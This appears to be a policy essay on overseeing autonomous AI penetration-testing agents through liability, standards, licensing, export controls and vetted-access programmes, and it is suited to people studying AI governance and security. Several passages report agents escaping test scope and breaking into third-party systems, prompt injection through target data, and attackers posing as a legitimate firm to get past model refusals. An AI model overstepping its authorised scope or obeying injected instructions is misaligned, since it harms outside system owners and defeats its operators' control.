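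The industry disagrees about what should enforce the limits. Ziegler argues that agents work too fast for a person to notice trouble and stop them in time, so XBOW relies on its automatic safety judge and blocks out-of-scope targets at the network level. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also wants technical blocks, but insists that the system "must not be fully autonomous" and that a person must approve ambiguous, high-risk steps. Ziegler is probably right that a person watching a screen would miss a fast mistake. But requiring approval before a dangerous step works however fast the agent is, although it slows the test.

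Neither method fully deals with a problem that Hanstock considers new to the trade. An agent reads material from the system under test, and hostile instructions in that material can change what the agent does. A contract can settle whether the firm or the client pays for the result, but it can't make the agent reliable.

Insurance could give firms another reason to control their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance advises clients to make sure both the services contract and the insurance policies explicitly cover the AI's autonomous actions. An insurer that had to pay for an agent's mistakes would have reason to inspect the firm's controls and charge more if they were poor. But insurers set prices from past claims, and autonomous agents are too new to have produced many.

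The most detailed set of professional rules is the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its guidance on web security. Its 173 requirements are divided into three cumulative tiers. The lowest tier has 72, which aim to keep the agent within scope, let someone stop it immediately and leave an audit trail. The middle tier adds 85, including tamper-proof records and findings that outsiders can verify. The highest tier adds 16 for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous systems.

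OWASP has no body to certify compliance with its standard and requires no outside audit, so a vendor can assess itself. OWASP dates version 0.1.0 to April 2026 and still lists the standard as an incubator project. A careful client can write the requirements into a contract and sue if the vendor breaks them. CREST's voluntary accreditation gives clients another way to tell vendors apart. These arrangements can work well when the client knows what to ask for and the vendor has a reputation to lose, but a vendor that fails every requirement can still sell to clients who don't ask.

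### The state bills and the fear of a chilling effect

disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, worries that laws written for AI companies will obstruct testers indirectly. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills in seven American states, four of which have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place duties on large developers of advanced models, such as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None creates an offence for security researchers. But none contains a safe harbour either, meaning a provision that protects authorised, good-faith research.

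Most testers depend on models that these developers control. A legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives a developer one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission to test the system. disclose.io calls this an inference, not a requirement of the bills, and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before legislators drafted any of the bills.

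Whether a bill covers authorised testing depends on its wording. Michigan's HB 4668 requires developers to plan for the risk of a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing a criminal from a tester with a signed contract. California and several other states refer to a model that carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test that a person directs, but it could include an autonomous agent on an authorised job. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it. disclose.io recommends this definition to other states and would also forbid developers to treat an authorised test as misuse.

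These laws concern disasters. Most apply to events with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, depending on the state, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary penetration test comes near that. But disclose.io argues that developers can't wait to see how much damage a request will cause, so they restrict any ability that could in theory cause that much.

This is plausible, but so far the evidence that refusals hinder defenders is stronger than the evidence that the laws cause those refusals. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Happe and colleagues report that when Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's Opus model refused to help because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. Those safeguards explain the refusal without reference to any state law. To show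 a chilling effect, disclose.io would need evidence that developers refused more authorised work after the laws passed, or because of them.

### Third parties have not consented

The client's consent covers its own systems, but an agent can also reach systems that belong to others. One agent did so when it mistook a real website for part of a test by Irregular. XBOW responds that the contract should exclude third parties, software should enforce that exclusion, and someone should be liable if both fail. It concedes that liability is not "simple or automatic".

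American criminal law may offer little help. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked lawyers and former officials whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers break-ins that an AI company's agent commits without anyone at the company ordering them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the present statute. Prosecutors have to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a firm whose agent acted without orders can say it did not know those facts.

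Other people Johnson interviewed find this excuse less and less believable. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company to have such an accident could claim surprise, because later ones would have known what their agents might do. But a firm can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that its own agent is inside a stranger's network today. Kajunju's argument therefore seems to support a civil claim for carelessness better than a criminal charge. Even then, the victim would have to notice the intrusion, trace it to the firm and prove a loss, and the firm would need enough money or insurance to pay.

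Hanstock suggests a clearer rule, modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. When a self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and liability passes to the "authorised entity" that put the car on the road. Under a similar rule, victims of a stray agent would know whom to hold liable. But the government authorises that entity in advance, so copying the whole arrangement would create a kind of licensing.

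Security researchers have faced the third-party problem before. Companies that invite outsiders to look for flaws often promise not to sue them, but HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* points out that this promise does not bind anyone else. HackerOne, which runs these programmes, therefore supports statutory protection, which Portugal has and Britain has planned. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Protecting Good Faith Security Research* describes similar protections in Belgium and Malta. These laws help honest researchers avoid prosecution but do much less for the owner of a system that such a researcher's agent has damaged.

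### Using an agent, selling it and publishing it

The argument from realistic testing justifies, at most, letting clients have an agent attack their own systems. It does not justify selling the agent or publishing it online, because a firm can run the test from its own servers without handing the agent over.

At least one commercial red team drew this distinction before autonomous agents were common. Outflank (2021) began selling its internal attack tools, but only to other red teams it had selected. It had found tools it published earlier in reports on breaches by criminals and states, and it did not want its "mayhem-level" tools to be misused in the same way. It continued to publish less dangerous work. Outflank said that sales would pay for research it could not otherwise afford. It also gave export controls as one reason for choosing its customers carefully, so professional ethics were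 not the only reason for its restraint.

In support of publication, scriptjunkie's outline credits Mimikatz, a published tool for stealing Windows passwords, with prompting stronger protections in Windows. It adds that free tools let people without money learn the trade, and that an American ban on sharing new techniques would conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. But Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, argues that publication saves attackers the cost of research and raises costs for defenders. He asks testers who release a tool to also release advice on detecting and stopping it.

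Researchers who build agents seldom go that far. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, 21 released their code and only eight reported a concrete measure against misuse. Mimikatz is also a poor comparison for agents. Microsoft could strengthen the part of Windows that Mimikatz attacked, but an agent looks for any weakness a target has, so no single company can fix the problem.

Another reason some practitioners who support sharing are becoming more selective is that AI models can learn from published techniques and help unskilled attackers use them. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks on clients, describes this risk in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. He still thinks that sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, but he expects the most advanced work to move into private, invitation-only groups.

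## The case for prior review and licensing

People who favour prior review want a public authority that can stop someone from selling an autonomous agent. A private group of professionals lacks that power, though it can refuse to share an attack technique with someone it distrusts. Supporters would have the government check a firm, its agent or its riskiest projects before anything runs against a real network, much as governments already check some laboratory work.

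### Why consent and lawsuits may not be enough

A client can weigh the risk that an agent will crash its servers against the benefit of finding its flaws. The owner of a website that the agent attacks by mistake gets no benefit and never agreed to the risk. If criminals steal the agent, the same is true of everyone they attack with it. Unless the law makes the firm and the client pay for the harm to these outsiders, both will probably spend too little on preventing it.

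The economist Steven Shavell, in a 1984 article comparing liability with regulation, gave two reasons why lawsuits may deter too little. Whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay for it, and the victims may never sue. Both seem to apply to commercial red teams. If a firm with Irregular's $80 million in funding did $10 billion of damage, its owners would lose no more than if it had done $100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little extra reason to guard against the worst cases. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, but Russian military intelligence released it on purpose, and no known accident during a test has done close to that much damage. The second problem can arise even with ordinary intrusions, because a victim may never trace one to the firm.

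Shavell also gave two reasons to prefer lawsuits, and they are probably the best arguments against licensing. Checking everyone costs a lot when only a few will cause harm, and a firm may understand its risks better than a regulator. Even AISI mistakenly gave one model a head start in its hardest test, and an ordinary licensing office would know much less about these models.

Clients, however, may know even less. A client can count the flaws an agent finds, but it can't easily tell whether the agent would stay within scope on an unfamiliar network. To clients, a vendor that has spent heavily on containment therefore looks much like one that hasn't, except that it has to charge more. A large bank can hire someone to investigate the difference, but a web shop paying AWS $1,200 for a test will not. A licence would at least mean that someone had checked the vendor's containment.

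Campaigners already make this argument about the companies that train AI models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders after a summer in which models had escaped human oversight and broken into other organisations' systems. They called for compulsory independent audits both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. Some of those break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, so the reasoning extends naturally to the firms that run such tests, but the groups asked only for rules on advanced AI and its developers.

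### Four things a government could control

People who call for "licensing" may have quite different rules in mind.

A **licence for the firm** controls who may sell attack services. The authority can vet the owners and staff, require insurance and incident reports, and withdraw the licence if the firm misbehaves. Because the licence covers the company, it still applies when the company changes the model inside its agent. But a firm with an excellent record can still build an agent that acts outside its authorised scope.

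**Approval of the agent** would address that directly, as when regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers. But an agent changes much faster than an aircraft. Happe and colleagues imagine a tool-maker who fits an agent with the best safeguards available. The customer or the model provider then swaps in a stronger model that gets round them, though the tool itself hasn't changed. They use the example to ask whether the tool-maker deserves blame, but it also raises a problem for inspectors, because an approval would have to name the model and lapse at each upgrade. XBOW upgrades whenever a better model appears. It might be more practical to approve the controls outside the model, such as a network block that keeps traffic within scope whichever model is running. A stronger model may get round those too, but an inspector can at least test them separately.

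A **permit for each high-risk project** is the closest of these designs to the American review of pathogen research. Happe and colleagues suggest something similar for security research, with boards that would judge before publication how likely a new model is to spread to attackers. In their example, researchers would not openly publish a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, and would test it only in isolation.

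Prior review would delay routine commercial work too much. If a review took the 90 days allowed for pathogen research, a typical AWS test, which lasts one day, would have to wait three months. Permits make sense only for a small class of projects, such as an attack on a working power grid or an attempt to give an agent a dangerous new ability. Someone would have to define that class, and American officials have found it difficult to define a similar one for pathogen research.

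**Export controls** govern who abroad may receive an agent or the knowledge needed to build one, but they don't address careless domestic testing.

### Human approval in regulated industries

The human oversight that Happe and colleagues want in regulated industries needs no new licensing office, because governments could require it under three existing laws:

- NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity in essential industries such as energy and health;
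- DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms;
- CIRCIA, an American law of 2022 on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure.

The duty would fall on the bank or hospital rather than the red team, but vendors that wanted them as customers would have to build human approval into their products.

This idea is attractive, but the three laws are not equally suited to it. DORA already regulates penetration tests in some detail. CIRCIA mainly requires operators to report incidents and ransom payments, so American officials would probably need new powers before they could use it to regulate how tests are run. In finance, the rule might change little at first, since none of the regulated testers that answered CREST's question lets AI run tests autonomously. It would matter more if competition later pushed those firms to run tests without a human.

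The value of human approval also depends on the approver's judgement. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely on an AI's judgement tend to accept it, and may approve destructive steps. They also expect AI to take over the junior work in which testers learn to recognise a bad decision. A rule that required only a signature could therefore be met by someone who no longer understood the action they were approving.

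The paper also raises the possibility of "proportionate restrictions" on access to dangerous models and tools until defenders are better prepared or technical controls become reliable. It gives no test for when either has happened, so temporary restrictions could last a long time.

The EU's AI Act does not amount to prior review of autonomous offensive agents. Happe and colleagues point out that it exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and research and testing done before a product reaches the market. They think this lets security firms develop offensive prototypes. A firm that releases its agent under an open-source licence may lose the exemption, but even then the Act's strict duties would apply only if the agent counted as "high-risk".

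### Three American bills

Three major bills on advanced AI are before Congress. As described by their sponsors or in the press, none would require a red team to get a licence for its agent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much the government can demand.

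| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could demand | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Announced on 3 December |
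| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Compliance with government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft of 2 December |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing in the ordinary sense, but it requires permission for models. Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the act as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A company that buys access to an approved model and builds an agent around it may not need permission for the agent.

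The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Her complaint is about tests, but the safety requirements apply to the laboratories that make frontier models.

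The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as an organisation that has trained one or started to. A red team that writes only a scaffold does not train a model, so it is not a frontier developer under this definition.

A red team that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model for hacking is a harder case. The count of operations includes both the original training run and the fine-tuning, so someone could argue that the red team has trained a frontier model. But the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor apply only to "large" developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Irregular's reported funding is 8% of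 that spending threshold. Amazon, which sells a penetration-testing agent, could easily meet both financial tests, but the bill would cover it only if it had also trained a large enough model.

The July text's definition of "deploy" also excludes a developer giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation. This exclusion is sensible if the aim is to encourage outside testing. But it means a laboratory could hand an unreleased model to a testing firm without "deploying" it, and some of the summer's accidents happened in such tests.

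The bill would require a licence only of "independent verification organisations", which would carry out the official assessments of "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. An applicant would submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a list of subcontractors, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Irregular might struggle to show that because its clients include AI laboratories, though it could perhaps work as a subcontractor. The listed grounds for revoking a licence mostly concern poor assessments and lost independence, and do not specifically include letting a model escape during a test.

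The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors of the July bill. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, so the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, is currently the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Like the DNA-screening bills, any of the three that has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months.

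All three bills could still affect red teams indirectly, because red teams depend on other companies' models. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may matter most, since it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a red team's agent, running on an OpenAI model, entered a third party's network by mistake, the network's owner might have a claim against OpenAI, which has far more money than the red team. It is uncertain how the rule would apply when another company had written the scaffold and chosen the target, but a developer facing such claims would probably scrutinize its red-team customers much more closely.

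Demand for outside testers is growing before anyone has settled how to oversee them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Approving testers: Singapore, Britain and the EU

Since April 2022, Singapore's Cybersecurity Act has required companies and freelancers that sell penetration testing or network monitoring to hold a licence from the Cyber Security Agency. A company's own security staff do not need one. The agency checks that the people in charge are "fit and proper", and licensees must keep basic records of their jobs for three years. Selling tests without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$50,000 and two years in prison.

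The cost to honest firms seems small. In Singapore, a company pays S$1,000 for a two-year licence, less than the price of most single tests. The government's first draft, in 2017, would have licensed individual testers too, but the government dropped that after consulting the industry. The benefit is harder to measure because there is no obvious earlier rate of abuse to compare with. Singapore licensed testers because they get deep access to clients' systems, not because many had been caught abusing it. The law defines a penetration test by what the service does, so it would probably cover a company that sells tests by an autonomous agent, but the regulator would license the company without examining the agent.

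Under Britain's CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test the systems of government bodies and critical infrastructure. Their testers must pass demanding assessments and hold security clearance. Only some clients require this approval, so a firm without it can still test private companies, and an unapproved agent can still attack a web shop that consents. The main burden on firms is the time and money they spend on approval, though the scheme also keeps small or foreign-staffed firms out of some public work. CHECK gives public bodies some assurance that a tester is competent and trustworthy, but it was not designed to reduce the misuse of hacking tools and provides little evidence about whether licensing would.

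The EU's DORA regulation, which has applied since January 2025, puts its duties on the client. Financial firms chosen by their regulators must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, on the live systems that support their critical functions. They may use only testers who are reputable, are insured against their own misconduct and negligence, and either hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. More detailed rules from 2025 require outside testers to supply a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and at least five references from earlier work. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks.

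These requirements suit human teams much better than agents. A start-up with a good agent may not have five references, and a manager's years of experience are weak evidence about what the software will do. The 12-week minimum gives human attackers time to move slowly and avoid detection, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra usually got into AISI's unwatched network in less than a day. DORA is also too recent to have much of a record, and its purpose is to make banks more resilient. Still, it shows that a government can set conditions for a dangerous test without licensing every company that might sell one.

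### Controlling tools: Germany and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In August 2007, Germany added section 202c to its criminal code, which made it an offence to prepare for computer crime by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit it. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and is now two. The word "purpose" was difficult to apply because a thief and an administrator checking for weak passwords can use the same password cracker.

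Some honest developers quit projects or withdrew tools before it was clear what the word meant. The German developer of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, gave up the project, and a developer in the United States took it over. The hacker group Phenoelit removed tools from its German website. To show how broad the law seemed, the magazine TecChannel filed a complaint against the federal government's information-security office for directing readers to a password cracker. Prosecutors declined to pursue it.

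The Federal Constitutional Court removed much of the uncertainty in May 2009. A security-company manager, a university lecturer and a computer user had challenged the law, and the court refused to hear their complaints because the law did not threaten what they were doing. A program falls under section 202c only if its maker intended it for crime, not merely because it could be used for one, and a tester who obtains a tool for authorised work lacks the intent the offence requires. The ruling made the law much less of a burden on legitimate testers, but it also means that the law hardly restricts a commercial red team that builds a powerful agent for honest clients. Any effect on criminals is hard to see. Recorded computer crime in Germany rose greatly in the following years, though nobody knows how much there would have been without the law.

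The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software did more damage to legitimate work. The participating states agreed to them in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They tried to protect ordinary research by controlling the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software rather than the software itself. But they also controlled the technology for developing it, which can include a detailed explanation of how to exploit a new flaw.

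In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export the controlled items anywhere except Canada, with a policy of refusing licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received almost 300 comments, many expressing concern about research and incident response. Google warned that it would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, and that its engineers might need one to discuss a flaw with colleagues abroad. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship from the Japanese edition of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new flaws, because of Japan's version of the controls. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent more than $1 million on legal research into the question.

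The United States abandoned the draft and returned to negotiations. In December 2017 the participating states exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They allow most exports of these tools without an individual licence, unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The same consent requirement governs penetration testing, and the drafters would have avoided much trouble by starting with it.

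There is little sign that the controls did much to reduce misuse in their early years. Italy gave Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, a general licence to export to dozens of countries. In July 2015 a hacker published the company's internal files, which showed that its past and current customers included Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy withdrew the general licence in 2016 and began to require approval for individual sales outside Europe. Licensing gave officials a way to restrict the company's exports, but they used it only after the leak.

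Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but has adopted its control lists. Its defence ministry reviewed and licensed exports of Pegasus, NSO Group's phone spyware, including sales to governments that used it against journalists and activists. A licensing office may have aims other than preventing misuse, such as pleasing a friendly government.

Happe and colleagues want security researchers to help draft any new export rules, and they want the rules to define the controlled items narrowly and exempt research explicitly. But a narrow definition may not cover all of an autonomous agent. The Wassenaar controls apply to products "specially designed" for intrusion, which might describe the agent's scaffold but not the general-purpose model that supplies most of its ability.

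In 2026 the American government applied export law to AI models themselves. Csernatoni and Pawlak's *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) describes a directive, in force as of July, that made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In practice this disabled the models for every customer. A commercial red team that relied on either model would have lost it, even if all its staff and clients were American. The Office of Rep. Lieu, promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down. That is an argument for a purpose-built power, which could have distinguished a vetted tester from an unknown foreign user.

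### Would firms move abroad?

The spyware trade offers some support for the warning by Happe and colleagues that strict rules in one country push work into others. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, moved much of its business from Cyprus to Greece after the Cypriot police began to investigate it. It was escaping a criminal investigation rather than a licensing requirement, but the move shows how easily a company can relocate when it has few heavy assets and delivers its product over the internet.

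Relocation is a much weaker objection to a rule that depends on where the client is. A foreign company that sells penetration tests to customers in Singapore needs the Singaporean licence too. A bank under DORA must hire testers who meet DORA's conditions, wherever they work. Moving abroad would not free a red team from either requirement unless it also gave up those customers. The burden of complying also matters. Few companies would leave a good market to avoid a fee of S$1,000, but more might leave if they needed a new approval every time they changed models.

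Rules on building and publishing agents are easier to escape. KisMAC survived because someone outside Germany could continue the work, and German users could still download the result. If one country required firms to get approval before publishing an agent's code, a developer elsewhere could publish similar code, and anyone could download it, including criminals in the country with the rule.

Governments have some influence over firms that leave, because many of the best models belong to American companies. The directive to Anthropic showed that Washington can cut off access from abroad very quickly. But a firm that can do its work with an open-weight model does not need Washington's permission. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models that anyone can run locally performed competitively in penetration testing.

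## The case for keeping the strongest agents to a few vetted users

A handful of companies own the strongest models, and red teams can only rent them, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Some people therefore think the developer should decide which red teams may use a highly capable model without its usual safeguards, at least until defenders have had time to repair the flaws such models can find. In 2022, Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, called this kind of arrangement structured access. The user sends requests to a service the developer monitors, and never receives a copy of the model.

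The model supplies most of an agent's ability, so a developer that controls the model controls most of what any scaffold built on it can do. A licensing office would have to track every firm that writes a scaffold. A developer already has an account for each customer and, without any new law, can see what that customer asks for and cut off access at once.

Identity checks matter because an honest red team's request can look just like a criminal's. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 told its AI model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. Three leading models refused the first and complied with the second.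 Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, want models to judge a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. That would make refusals more consistent, but someone would still have to check who is asking, because the content doesn't show whether a client has agreed to the attack.

### How access widened in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the 11 outside partners that got the model first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Amazon's cloud arm and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in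 free use. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It said it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either.

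A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed some high-risk requests to a weaker model, and that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative, so legitimate security work might be diverted too. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It seems to have accepted less precision to release the model sooner.

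The American export directive then interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. On 6 October it began accepting applications for the Mythos line through its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and $40 per million of output. The original Glasswing prices, once the free credits ran out, were $25 and $125. In six months, access to the model line had widened from about 50 organisations to any security professional who could pass the lowest level of checks, and the price had fallen by about two thirds.

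OpenAI aimed at a larger group from the start. Its February pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), combined identity checks with an invitation-only programme for teams that needed less restricted models. In April, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI began extending the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new model trained to refuse less security work.

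In May, within about a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly on par with Mythos. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos would have achieved much less if OpenAI had released its model to everyone.

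In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as investigating a break-in, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as penetration testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test of how often its models complete advanced offensive requests:

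| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

So for a red team, Blue was barely better than an ordinary account. But the test measures how often a model complies, and the models differed much less in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests of finding and exploiting flaws and worse on others. Anthropic likewise describes the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. A vetted red team mainly gets a model that doesn't refuse the work, so vetting protects the public only as well as the public version's safeguards do.

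In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Organisations need separate approval to use it, even if they already have Daybreak Red. OpenAI's help page shows that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into AISI's hardest network, refuses fewer requests only for organisations with Red approval.

### What a red team has to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration tests and the development of offensive tools, with up to 75 approved users in each organisation. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 approved users in each organisation. All tiers prohibit activities such as extortion and the mass destruction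 of data.

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access first proves its identity with its legal name, address and registration number, and may have to verify the person applying. It then describes its work and supplies evidence of it. An accreditation from CREST or Britain's CHECK scheme is enough, as is a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been in business for a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has a recent client reference or a redacted report. Every applicant for this tier must attest to security controls, including background checks on staff and limits on outbound network traffic.

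Anthropic aims to finish its reviews within two weeks, although high demand has slowed them. That is still much faster than the 90 days allowed for a pathogen review, and a small firm could provide the evidence required. But that evidence is about the firm, not its clients. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The documents it lists for testing firms do not include that confirmation, though these firms must still follow its usage policy.

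At first, approval covers only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm needs a further approval for each service it sells. Its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may see only the finished product. Anthropic will also approve some products that customers use themselves, but only for defensive work and only if the customer can't direct the model. It doesn't yet take applications for other customer-operated products. These terms seem to bar a self-service attack agent like XBOW's from running on Claude with Red Team Access, unless the company has negotiated separate terms. Anthropic's contract is therefore stricter about selling autonomous agents than American, British or EU law.

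OpenAI also forbids ordinary Daybreak members to use their access for customers. But approved partners can use its models in products and client engagements, including red teaming, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

Once a firm has access, Anthropic normally keeps data from the firm's use of a Mythos model for 30 days to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Monitoring has to cover a customer's requests together because, as Linder and colleagues point out, an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that look harmless separately. If Anthropic sees a violation of its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but the programme's terms mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

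Commercial makers of offensive agents have passed these checks. Ridge Security (2026) says that Anthropic verified it in May, which let the team behind its agent use Claude for offensive work that it blocks by default. The penetration-testing firm BreachLock (2026) announced in July that it had also been admitted. Both announcements are advertising and predate the programme's extension to Mythos, but they show that Anthropic did not limit access to banks and software makers.

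### Private companies choosing the defenders

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access might lose clients to a competitor that had it, however good its staff were. The developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Amazon, which sells a penetration-testing agent, was among the first to receive Mythos Preview. OpenAI offers a tool for authorised security assessments called Daybreak Red Team, so it may compete with firms whose requests for access it judges. Nobody has shown that either developer turned down a rival for commercial reasons, but this would be hard for an outsider to discover.

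OpenAI shares part of this concern. It wrote in April, a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its answer is to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the decision over time. This works better for Blue than for Red. Red is generally open only to organisations, and OpenAI also weighs the intended use and the applicant's value to wider security. Anthropic suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work. Its published criteria partly address the charge of favouritism, since a rejected firm can at least see what it was supposed to provide.

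The government also influences which organisations developers admit. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributed the opposition to concerns about security and computing capacity. Officials including the AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government.

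About five weeks later, Anthropic announced 150 new members, twice the number the White House had reportedly opposed adding, and said it had worked closely with the government. The opposition may have delayed the expansion, but it didn't prevent it. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. This gives a public authority some say over the most dangerous work, but a British red team testing a British power grid may depend on officials in Washington for access.

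### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

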